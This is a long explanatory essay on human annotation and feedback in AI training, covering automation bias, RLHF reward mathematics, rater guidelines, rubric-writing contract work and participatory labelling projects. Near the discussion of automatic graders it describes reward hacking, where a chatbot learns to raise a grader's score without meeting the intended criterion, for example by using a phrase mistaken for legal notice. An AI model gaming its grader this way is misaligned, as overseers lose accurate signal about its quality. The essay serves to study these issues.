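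People can become more sceptical of a model's labels without getting better at finding errors. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation*, Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of students with a model's estimate of how engaged each student was. In the first scenario, participants saw the real estimates. In the second, the researchers replaced each score x with 100 − x, so a student the model rated 90% engaged appeared as 10%. In the third, they showed the real estimates but told participants that the model had a record of poor performance. Twenty-nine people completed the second and third scenarios.

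Participants mostly accepted the real estimates and corrected the falsified ones, though some found this frustrating. So people don't accept every estimate a model gives them. But this was an easy test, because a student who is obviously paying attention doesn't look 10% engaged. The warning about poor performance also made participants adjust the scores more than in the first scenario, even though the model was no worse than before. This effect was not much smaller than that of falsifying the scores (0.55 standard deviations against 0.73). Some of these adjustments may have been improvements, but the study did not score them against independent labels.

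### Ways to reduce over-reliance

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the model's suggestion until the annotator has given an answer. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset about what a speaker's words reveal about the speaker, annotators saw the model's labels only after making a first judgement. The model could then point out labels they had missed. For example, annotators had overlooked an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. On the items that an expert later re-examined, the labels annotators had given were usually right, but they had often missed about half of the labels that applied. These items were chosen for disagreement, so annotators probably missed a smaller share across the whole dataset.

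*SciPaths* (2026) used a similar procedure with experts, who identified the earlier contributions that had made a scientific discovery possible. Those who used a language model first read the paper and drafted their own answer. In a pilot, agreement on the contributions ranged from about 69% to 78% and was similar for pairs with and without a model's help. This would be expected if the experts kept their independence, but they used different models, so even those who relied on the suggestions would not all have been influenced in the same way. Neither project ran a randomised comparison of its procedure with showing the suggestion first.

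In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for sentiment and emotion, then labelled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. With only two annotators and 40 texts in the first phase, the study is weak evidence that suggestions are harmless, though it shows clearly why a project with a budget would use them.

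An alternative is to give annotators the model's evidence without its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having raters check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right 87.7% of the time, compared with an average of 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority vote of several raters.

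The researchers first divided the work by the AI's confidence, which they measured by how often it reached the same verdict in 50 runs on each sentence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Giving just those sentences to people raised accuracy across the whole set to 89.3%.

They then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. When the display included the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. They did better when it showed only the AI's search results and selected quotations, which they could use without adopting its conclusion, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

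Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing a model's confidence might reduce its influence on annotators, but the DeepMind result gives reason to doubt this. Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a fact-checking experiment. People found explanations useful for noticing where the AI might be unreliable, but the underlying evidence mattered most to them. They looked at sources much more when that evidence appeared next to the AI's answer than when they were given the usual links.

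The benefit of showing annotators evidence may not last. As the raters in Jain and colleagues' experiments gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and displays that steered them towards a verdict began to make their ratings worse. A requester therefore can't test a display once and assume that it will still suit the same annotators months later.

People may also resist a model's influence better when they have their own source of information. In the randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's report on a patient before the consultation. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without a report. It did little better than chance, though it could have missed a subtle influence. The doctors could question and examine the patient themselves,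 whereas an annotator with a two-sentence quote can't ask anyone for more information.

Finally, requesters can choose what annotators review. Nakamura and colleagues propose running several models and sending annotators the texts on which the models disagree, which are often the ones the instructions don't settle. Annotators would then spend their time on hard cases and might find faults in the codebook, which comes closer to oversight than approving thousands of easy labels. This method would miss errors that all the models share. A requester could look for those errors by having annotators label a random sample without suggestions, which would also provide a fair test set.

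### Annotators who consult a chatbot themselves

That last safeguard works only if people who are supposed to work without a language model actually do. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky describes a study in which 161 Prolific workers summarised scientific abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier on summaries written by people before chatbots existed and summaries produced by GPT-4 and ChatGPT, then used it to estimate how many of the new summaries came from a model. They found that workers often used language models and that this could make their output more uniform.

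*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. The true share may be higher, because people who suspect using them is against the rules have a reason to deny doing so. Requesters can reduce the practice, but not end it, by forbidding it, disabling copying and pasting, or presenting the text as an image.

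Choosing a label from a menu takes less effort than writing a summary, so workers gain less by asking a chatbot. Schroeder and colleagues' control group probably did not use chatbots on a large scale, since its labels matched GPT-4's poorly. But a worker who is paid by the task, or who fears a low accuracy score, has good reason to consult a model whose labels match those of careful coders more often than other crowd workers' labels do. A requester who hires five people to check one model's labels may then unknowingly be paying for labels from another model.

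## Rating chatbots and writing the criteria they are graded by

The language models that now suggest labels to annotators learned how to answer questions partly from other annotators, who compared chatbots' answers and chose the better ones. These raters probably influence AI systems more than annotators who circle tomatoes in images, because their choices affect how a chatbot talks to all its users. But they follow instructions that someone else wrote, and the mathematics of the training shows how changing those instructions affects the chatbot.

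### From a rater's choice to a chatbot's behaviour

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a precursor of ChatGPT:

1. Annotators wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
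2. For about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot so that its scores rose.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 separate comparisons, so one rater can supply a lot of data quickly. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater will prefer:

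P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. If A and B have equal scores, the prediction is 50%, and the further A is ahead, the closer the prediction gets to 100%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. One can also run the formula backwards to find the gap that a given level of preference produces:

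r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

Suppose a user asks something the chatbot can't know for certain. Answer A admits the doubt, and answer B makes a confident guess. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap between the answers' scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. The company then adds a line to the instructions telling raters to reward honesty about uncertainty, and 90% choose A. The gap rises to ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.20, more than five times as large, although the answers and the raters are the same.

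Thirty percent of raters have changed their choice. Some may have been persuaded that admitting doubt is better, while others still prefer the confident answer and are complying, but the reward model learns the same scores either way.

The third step trains the chatbot to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, full training would in theory multiply the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B by e^(gap/β). The table shows how often it would then give A if it originally gave the two answers equally often.

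| Penalty β | 60% of raters prefer A | 90% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The chatbot reproduces the split among the raters when the penalty is strong, but gives the majority's answer nearly every time when it is weak. The preference of the 40% who chose B then hardly shows in its answers, much as when annotators lose a majority vote. OpenAI set β at 0.02, a weaker penalty than any in the table, though real training stops well short of the theoretical limit. New instructions therefore have their largest effect when they turn a minority preference into a majority one.

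OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward "epistemic humility", and the instruction seems to have reached the model in this way. When the researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, although the pumpkin would probably explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction led raters to favour answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned to do the same. They didn't train a second model without the instruction to check, but nobody else had an obvious reason to want the model to hedge on such questions.

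### How OpenAI and Anthropic instructed raters in 2022

OpenAI recruited about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75% for each. According to the review *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), developers commonly screen raters this way, keeping those who agree closely with experts. A company can thus get the judgements it wants by hiring people who already judge as its researchers do, without changing anyone's mind.

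The contractors also received detailed instructions, which the researchers revised during the project, and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to give most weight to truthfulness and harmlessness, because that was what it "really" cared about. The contractors' own values probably did not change between the two stages. They were applying the company's priorities, as annotators under prescriptive guidelines do.

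Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, took a looser approach and mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit, hoping to benefit from the variety of their views. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose the more helpful and honest of two answers at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful of the two.

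| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom had produced some 80% of the data when Anthropic reviewed their work |
| Selection | Screening test that included agreement with researchers | Spot-checks of how well and how variously they wrote |
| Guidance | Detailed criteria and an order of priority | Short instructions, with the main terms largely left open |
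| Reported agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between raters and researchers |

The last row compares two different things. A closer comparison for Anthropic's 63% is OpenAI's earlier paper on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where raters and researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Corrected for the 50% agreement expected by chance with two answers, 73% becomes 0.46 and 63% becomes 0.26.

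Anthropic's short instructions probably don't explain the whole difference. Its raters had long, open-ended conversations, which are harder to compare than summaries, and the researchers suspected that the roughly 320 examples behind the 63% were a poor sample. OpenAI's researchers also disagreed with one another about summaries. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussions may have persuaded them, or they may just have settled on a convention, which was the purpose of the "alignment meetings" in Sofia.

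The InstructGPT figures also cast some doubt on how much the screening contributed. OpenAI hired a second group who had not taken the test or produced any of the training data, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more than the screened raters. The two groups may have compared different answers, so this doesn't prove that screening was useless, but people from the same recruiters can evidently agree without being screened.

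The second group mattered because a model may learn to exploit the quirks of the people who trained it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, had called it "perilous" to test a model with those same people for this reason. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. In another test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of those made by other raters. Much of what the models learned was therefore common to the raters, though their shared recruitment may explain some of this.

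### What the raters' influence amounted to

The raters' choices changed the models. At OpenAI, raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. At Anthropic, the definition of helpfulness depended heavily on the tastes of about 20 prolific crowdworkers.

The question raters had to answer affected how much of that influence was their own. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), researchers collected preferences about the same chatbot answers in two ways. When raters gave one overall preference, they agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the original disagreement probably arose because raters weighed the two qualities differently. Separate questions make the data more consistent, but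 developers, rather than raters, then decide during training how much helpfulness to give up for safety.

Bai and colleagues found that a preference model (their name for a reward model) trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. The two goals can conflict. For example, an answer that refuses to help plan a bank robbery is harmless but unhelpful, so the two models would rank it very differently.

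Raters also do a poor job of enforcing accuracy when they lack the time or means to check facts. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. In a test the researchers wrote, the better answer to a question about US presidential elections admitted ignorance, while the worse one explained the system fluently but got the numbers wrong. The preference models strongly favoured the wrong explanation, the kind of confident mistake an overseer should catch. This example may have been unusually hard for them because it was written by humans, and they had learned only from answers that models wrote.

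OpenAI's raters couldn't see where an answer would be used, so they lacked some of the information that oversight needs. The researchers at first asked them to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how the answers would be used. A violent passage, for example, might be dangerous in one product but useful for training software to recognise violence.

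Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its raters, the researchers who wrote the raters' instructions, and the OpenAI customers who sent the prompts, and that none of these groups represents everyone the model affects. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. All 19 said the instructions had made their task clear, and nearly all said they enjoyed it. Contented raters may have been more likely to answer a voluntary survey from the company paying them, but detailed control over how they labelled doesn't seem to have made the job miserable.

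### American raters with little time or training

More recent reports from the United States describe worse conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and in-depth interviews with 15. Survey respondents' median pay was $15 an hour. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

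The survey also asked about control over the work. Regular assignments without adequate training were a problem for 87%. More than half of the workers who have an "average estimated time" for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also list unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' complaints. Dissatisfied people may have been more willing to answer a union's survey, and the respondents include people who rate search results, so the percentages don't precisely describe chatbot raters. But the complaints resemble those from the Indian annotation centres, where clients set the pace.

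The effect of haste on chatbot training depends on how raters cope with it. Suppose 80% of raters who read carefully would choose answer A over B, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. If half the raters run out of time and choose at random, A wins only 65% of the comparisons and the gap falls to 0.62, though the reward model still scores A higher.

The damage is worse if hurried raters all use the same shortcut, such as picking whichever answer sounds more confident. If this leads 80% of them to choose B, their choices cancel out those of the careful readers, and the gap is zero. Training on these ratings then doesn't steer the chatbot toward the answer that careful readers prefer. Adding more raters would solve the first problem but not the second, because the new raters would use the same shortcut.

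### Professionals who write rubrics

By 2025, AI companies had a further reason to doubt simple comparisons. *You Could Be Next* (Josh Dzieza, 2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on conversations with more than 30 workers. It reports that models trained on ratings had become very good at sounding smart but were still too unreliable. Programming was an exception, because software can check whether code works. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so companies began paying professionals to write down exactly what a good one contains. Such a list of criteria for grading a model's answer to a task is called a rubric.

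In an invented example, a lawyer writes a rubric for the task "Tell a tenant that the rent is going up", and a grader, which may be a person or another language model, applies it to two letters.

| Criterion | Points | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the notice the law requires | 5 | Yes | No |
| States the new rent and the starting date | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain, polite language | 2 | No | Yes |
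| Total | 10 | 8 | 5 |

If developers use the total as the reward, the chatbot learns to write letters like A. If the lawyer had given two points for legal notice and five for plain language, B would have won by the same margin. She can assign these points without seeing either letter. Developers can then use the rubric to score thousands of new answers to the same task, whereas a rater who compares two answers has judged only those two. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes companies' demand for people who can judge whether a text is clear and accurate, which is ordinary editorial work. This work makes much better use of a professional's knowledge than choosing options from a drop-down menu.

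Mercor, a start-up in San Francisco, is one of the largest suppliers of this work. It began in 2023 by matching engineers with technology companies. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, had recruited engineers for Scale AI, and after they complained about missing pay, he decided to sell training data directly, according to *Feeding the machine*, an earlier Verge article. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that the company places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, an average of about $133 each.

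Pay varies widely. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions $150 an hour and more for some specialists, and Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, gives $30 to $50 for experts on Scale AI's platform Outlier. Some workers Dzieza met earned good money, including a playwright who made $10,000 a month.

Different people may write a rubric's criteria, grade those criteria, and write the "golden output", an ideal answer that meets them all. Workers may also have to record each step they took towards that answer as if they were a chatbot thinking to itself, which is uncomfortably close to the boot-camp advice to think like a machine. Clients often want rubrics only for tasks that their model fails, so workers must first find a "stumper", a request the model can't handle.

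A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours and then went to reviewers she didn't know. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and didn't explain what the project was for. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Two days after she started, Mercor paused the project, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over.

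A later project was almost the same, but she also had to stump the model, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker in the article described a similar decline in pay and time as projects went on. One retail expert's time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. Under this pressure, she turned off the monitoring software and consulted the kind of system she was supposed to be testing, asking two chatbots how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer. Mercor forbids this, and the client was paying for human expertise.

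The monitoring software, Insightful, tracked work to the second and could mark time as unproductive, which Mercor might then deduct from pay. Chris, a former reality television writer, said colleagues who admitted going over the time limit were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching the software off while he read instructions and working the extra time for free. When workers asked for guidance, he said, a manager might reply with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment", although they could lose the job if they judged wrongly. Gonzalo faced the same combination of vague rules and strict penalties on Workerhub.

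Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. The companies also say that monitoring records hours accurately and catches workers who use AI. Since most interviewees used pseudonyms and spoke to a reporter about a job that troubled them, their accounts can't show how typical such treatment is. The instability of the work is better established, because a senior employee of another data company described it too. He said that data companies avoid making promises to workers because their own customers don't keep them informed.

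### Is writing the criteria a form of oversight?

A rubric writer comes closer to oversight than most annotators because she can set the standard herself. If a pharmacist adds ten points for a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, the chatbot may learn to give that warning even if nobody at the client had thought of it. Her judgement is also more independent than the Sofia annotators' because she learned her standards in her profession rather than from the client's PDF.

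The working conditions at Mercor don't all count equally against the view that annotators oversee AI systems. Having other people review an annotator's work is compatible with oversight, and it would be worrying if a pharmacist could approve her own rubrics unchecked. Monitoring software is unpleasant, and the deadlines it enforces may leave less time to think, but an overseer can work under supervision, as pilots do.

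The unnamed client is a more serious obstacle. A chemist who doesn't know the client or its product can judge whether an answer about a reaction is correct, but not whether the model should give that answer to the public or whether a warning suits its users. Confidentiality agreements also stop workers who discover the client's name from telling colleagues, so a worker who notices a dangerous pattern may be unable to find out whether others have seen it.

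The sudden endings keep workers from seeing the results of their work. Dzieza explains that an AI company often buys a batch of data, pauses the project while it tests the effect on its model, and then orders something different or stops. During the pause, the company finds out whether the rubrics improved the model, while the people who wrote them are usually waiting for a message about their next task or looking for another job.

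Annotators also cannot stop the model's release or insist on a criterion that the client rejects. Their main power is to decline the work. Scale AI told AFP that its workers are warned about sensitive topics and can stop a task whenever they choose. A lawsuit against Mercor alleges that a man who found himself recording sexually explicit scripts risked losing access to work if he stopped. The two companies may treat refusals differently. But even when workers can refuse a task freely, their refusal doesn't change what the client does with it.

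These professionals help to set the standards for a model but don't oversee it, much as someone who writes exam questions doesn't decide whether a candidate may practise medicine. There is less reason to think that the work reshapes their professional judgement, since nobody in the article describes coming to see good writing or good law differently. The most visible effect is on their lives outside the task. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, described screaming at her child when new tasks arrived in the evening, and Katya left dinner whenever she heard the alert. These accounts are good evidence of strain, but not of how common or lasting it is.

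### Company principles and automatic graders

While professionals have taken on more detailed criteria, AI companies have moved the general rules into their own documents. This had partly happened by the time of InstructGPT, whose raters followed an order of priority set by OpenAI. Anthropic went further at the end of 2022 with constitutional AI, a method for which its staff wrote a short list of principles for a harmless assistant. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced crowdworkers' judgements of harm in training, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

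The reward formula stays the same, but the probability now describes a model's choice. A developer can change that choice by editing a sentence in the written principles and having the model judge all the pairs again, instead of giving new instructions to dozens of people, some of whom may misunderstand or disagree. The researchers described the list of principles as the only human oversight in this part of the training, so the people who write the principles provide the oversight, rather than the people who rate answers.

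There are good arguments for doing this. Fewer people have to read instructions for making poison. Published principles are also easier to criticise than the private tastes of 20 crowdworkers, and OpenAI began publishing its own in 2024 with its Model Spec. But readers still can't see the thousands of rubrics and their weights, which may determine how a general principle applies to a letter to a tenant.

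In 2022, Anthropic's largest preference model already agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The model had learned from the crowdworkers' choices, but combining many of them could smooth out individual mistakes. This comparison used the same small and possibly poor sample as the 63% figure.

Training a chatbot against an automatic grader reinforces any answer that scores well, including answers the grader scores well by mistake. Bai and colleagues measured this by splitting their comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained a chatbot to score well on the first model and used the second as a check. The two models' scores stayed close until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model rated the chatbot higher than the second did, so the chatbot was partly learning to raise its score in ways that did not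 reflect the raters' general preferences.

Small errors also add up in a long rubric. If a grader judges each criterion correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten criteria right for only about 60% of answers (0.95^10). Many of the errors will be harmless, but if a chatbot learns to use a phrase that the grader always mistakes for legal notice, it can get five points every time without giving the notice.

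People therefore still make many of the decisions. Company staff choose the principles, the grading model and when to stop training. Outside professionals write rubrics and look for tasks that the newest model fails. Both may check a sample of the grading model's work, ideally by grading it themselves before they see the model's grades. But demand for any particular skill may not last. A linguist in Dzieza's article wrote three or four rubrics a week until late 2025, when he was lucky to stump the model once a week, and then the project ended.

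Paid raters who check the grader can find faults in the company's rules as well as in its models. But if the grader correctly applies a bad principle, a rater who objects is in the same position as Carl with his answer key, and the company may record the disagreement as her error.

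## Projects in which annotators set the questions and categories

Annotators in commercial projects usually have little to gain from objecting to a category. A few researchers have invited such objections and let annotators help rewrite the categories. Others have helped data workers study their own workplaces. These projects can show what annotators do with authority they usually lack.

### Workshops on news reports of feminicide

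In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) describe a project on how journalists report feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The researchers wanted a dataset that marked harmful reporting habits, such as blaming the victim, and good ones, such as telling readers where to find help. The dataset might later support a tool for journalists, but the researchers left open whether to build one. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 people from 35 countries took part, all with some expertise in journalism or gender issues.

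The researchers drafted a first list of categories from published reporting guidelines. At an online workshop in December 2024, 50 people split into small groups, labelled one to three articles each and discussed their labels. The researchers then used the transcripts and written feedback to revise the list. They added passive sentences that excuse the killer, which participants had pointed out are common in Spanish-language news. They also extended the task to photographs, because participants had discussed how pictures frame a story. Participants could therefore change the questions they were answering, which annotators under descriptive guidelines cannot do.

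A single list did not suit everybody. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and in Spanish this became *crimen pasional*, a phrase that people have long used to excuse such killings. Participants also disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a crime. Gao and colleagues held separate workshops in 2025, with 31 people in Spanish and 14 in English. They aimed for "tactical consensus", a working agreement that a group negotiates for a particular purpose and setting, rather than a majority vote. Agreement was easier for the Spanish speakers, who mostly came from Latin America, than for the English speakers, who came from countries as different as Nepal and Kenya.

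In the Caribbean group, participants read a Cuban article about a 17-year-old from a poor settlement whose ex-husband had allegedly killed her with "several machete blows". One participant had labelled the mention of the machete as sensationalism. Another argued that naming such a weapon in a story about a poor community also marks its residents as a violent kind of people, which the draft list called "othering". The first participant came to see the detail as both and proposed a broader definition of "othering".

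This is a shift in judgement, and it is better documented than any in the fieldwork from Sofia or Buenos Aires, because the transcript contains the first label, the argument and the new view. Nobody risked losing pay by disagreeing. Politeness may still have contributed, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' shared feminist commitments reduced friction. But the participant gave a reason for the change and applied it to the definition, which suggests persuasion more than compliance.

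Other groups found gaps in the list. Participants in the Mexican group noticed that an article lowered a victim's standing by dwelling on her work as an escort, while it raised the man's by first calling him a "client" and then a "banker". They proposed labels for what articles say about the perpetrator. In the European group, one participant objected to the many paragraphs on how a murder happened, while another said that details of earlier threats helped reveal a pattern of abuse. They concluded that "sensationalism" described the quality of the information and that an excessive quantity needed its own label.

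After the workshops, 28 people labelled articles on their own, an average of 15.5 each. They had a group chat and a weekly discussion hour, and they continued to propose changes. When they noticed that the dataset contained few examples of good reporting, they looked for more. The Venezuelan workers' chat groups had mostly helped members give the expected answers, whereas the annotators in this group could change which answers were expected.

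The study provides good evidence that annotators can improve a list of categories, but much less evidence about the labels. Gao and colleagues don't compare labels made with the first and last versions of the list, and they report no measure of agreement. The study does include one small observation about accuracy. The facilitators began with an article they had labelled in advance, and participants in one group found six further problems in it.

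The process took months, while Gao and colleagues estimate that a small team could have defined the task alone and had a platform complete it in a week. Splitting the workshops by language doubled the organising work. Participants received $60 for a follow-up workshop, or $100 if they led a group, and between $40 and $190 for labelling articles afterwards. At those rates, the roughly 430 labelled articles would have cost between $4,000 and $10,000 in total, or about $9 to $23 each. That excludes the researchers' own time, which was probably the largest cost.

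The researchers also kept a good deal of control. They wrote the first list, turned the discussions into revisions and set the pay. They considered consulting participants about pay but decided against it, partly because budgets and university rules left little to decide.

### Data workers who research their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry publishes reports, films, comics and podcasts that data workers have made about their jobs. It lets workers decide what to ask about the work but gives them no authority over the labels. It is modelled on a list of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions.

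*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of a project that engaged 25 data workers from ten countries between 2023 and 2025. All of them were already involved in organising workers at some level. Each received training in research methods and had an adviser from the organising team. The workers chose their own questions, then interviewed or surveyed colleagues, with a budget to pay them. They also chose the format of the result and kept authorship, and local lawyers checked each piece before publication. The project paid €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours, or €1,750 to €2,450 per person.

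*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes a related project in which the African Content Moderators Union and the organisation PersonalData.IO met weekly for seven months and changed a survey's wage brackets to fit local salaries. The change was small, but brackets designed for European wages could have put nearly every respondent in the lowest one.

The inquiry *Annotate to Educate* (Alrayes, 2024) draws on Alrayes's own work as an annotator in Syria and on conversations with colleagues. He says that training guidelines omit some of a project's criteria, so annotators have to work out the missing ones by making mistakes and redoing their work. By then the project is often over, and the next one has different criteria. One colleague, Moaiad, expected a five-hour day but spent another five hours correcting his mistakes. In a later article, *From Energy Crises to Earnings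 Cuts*, Alrayes adds that companies reject work without telling annotators why.

The Polish annotators who labelled manipulation felt they had learned something useful outside the project. Alrayes, by contrast, describes knowledge that loses its value when the project ends, because it is mostly knowledge of one requester's preferences. His account supports the claim that annotators must learn to comply, but it gives little reason to think that this learning changes them for long.

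For *Unveiling*, Gebrekidan (2026) interviewed 11 of TikTok's data workers in London before the company's mass layoffs there in August 2025. The moderators had a target of 172 videos an hour, or one every 21 seconds. They had one minute to check the policy when deciding which rule applied, almost as long as the target allowed for three videos. When decisions on a post differed, quality analysts settled the case. Julius, who had moderated for more than two years, said such cases had lately begun to go automatically to the company's "performance improvement plan" as well. He described the plan as a way to get rid of people who scored below 90% at least three times in a row. Moderators could dispute a decision, but he called the process stressful and a waste of everyone's time.

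If Julius is right, TikTok already had a way to find unclear rules, because it collected the posts on which people disagreed. Penalizing disagreement gives moderators a reason to avoid it, so the company learns less about where its rules are unclear.

Colleagues may speak more frankly to a fellow worker than to a visitor approved by their employer, as in Sofia. But a project that recruits people who are already organising will probably collect more grievances than one that samples workers at random. Milagros Miceli also led the earlier fieldwork in Argentina and Bulgaria, so the Inquiry isn't fully independent of it. Miceli and colleagues admit that the organisers sometimes shaped the structure and editing of a piece. They also describe a worker-researcher whose support for neoliberal economic policies and criticism of socialism fit poorly with the project's Marxist principles. These 25 people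 can't speak for data workers in general, but they can identify procedures that outsiders wouldn't know to ask about.

### Interpretation in ordinary Chinese projects

Workers also have to use their judgement in projects that give them no formal say. In *Good for tech*, Di Wu (2023) used 19 interviews and two field trips to study a Chinese organisation, given the pseudonym ENABLE. Disabled people run ENABLE, and its annotators, who have visual or physical impairments, label requests to smart-home devices for a large technology company that Wu calls AITech.

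Many of the requests reach the annotators as fragments of text, without the speaker's intonation or the rest of the conversation. One Mandarin phrase, roughly "you say you like me huh", could be a question about what somebody had said, a demand to say it, or a question about what somebody thinks. They have to choose a meaning that will lead the device to respond correctly. Other ENABLE workers judge whether a sound clip is clear, although one of them pointed out that everyone's ears and accents are different.

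In *Annotating with care, for care*, Guanqin He (2026) calls annotation a form of "meaning-making" under constant ambiguity. Her example is Zhang Na, an annotator in rural north-western China who recognised a road sign near her home in data for self-driving cars and realised that a mistake could send a neighbour down a dangerous road. Zhang said she now checks for traffic rules and construction zones when she walks down the street. This is a change in her behaviour outside the task, but it is one person's account, and she was still doing the job. The example also illustrates her sense of responsibility more than how she resolved an ambiguous label.

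ENABLE provides stronger evidence of interpretation, but also of compliance. A quality checker sampled each set of labels and sent the whole set back if accuracy fell below 98%. Annotators responded by training themselves to listen as the checker did, regardless of what they heard. The rules changed almost weekly, and people who remembered earlier versions were better at predicting how the client would interpret the new ones. The work clearly took skill, but much of that skill went into working out the checker's or the client's interpretation.

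### What a feedback channel would cost

A requester could accept all this and still argue that ten months of workshops are unnecessary, because annotators could report problems in an ordinary meeting and the requester could then fix the instructions or the product. The best evidence for this argument is ENABLE, whose annotators met AITech's developers every week to report trends and problems and recommend changes. The developers often adjusted a product feature in response. "We are the ones who understand the users most," said Danni, a blind annotator. After comparing ENABLE with other contractors for a year, AITech found that ENABLE's work was better.

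The meetings probably contributed to this result, but nobody has measured by how much. ENABLE also had fixed salaries, group rather than individual targets, and annotators who stayed for a long time, partly because Chinese employers offered disabled people few alternatives. Wu calls the organisation an exception and gives no figures for what the meetings cost.

A rough calculation suggests that meeting could take little of annotators' time. An hour's meeting takes up 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and annotators recover that time if it saves each of them an hour of corrections. Moaiad spent half of his working day on corrections, which would come to 20 hours in a 40-hour week. At that rate, the meeting would need to prevent only one of those 20 hours.

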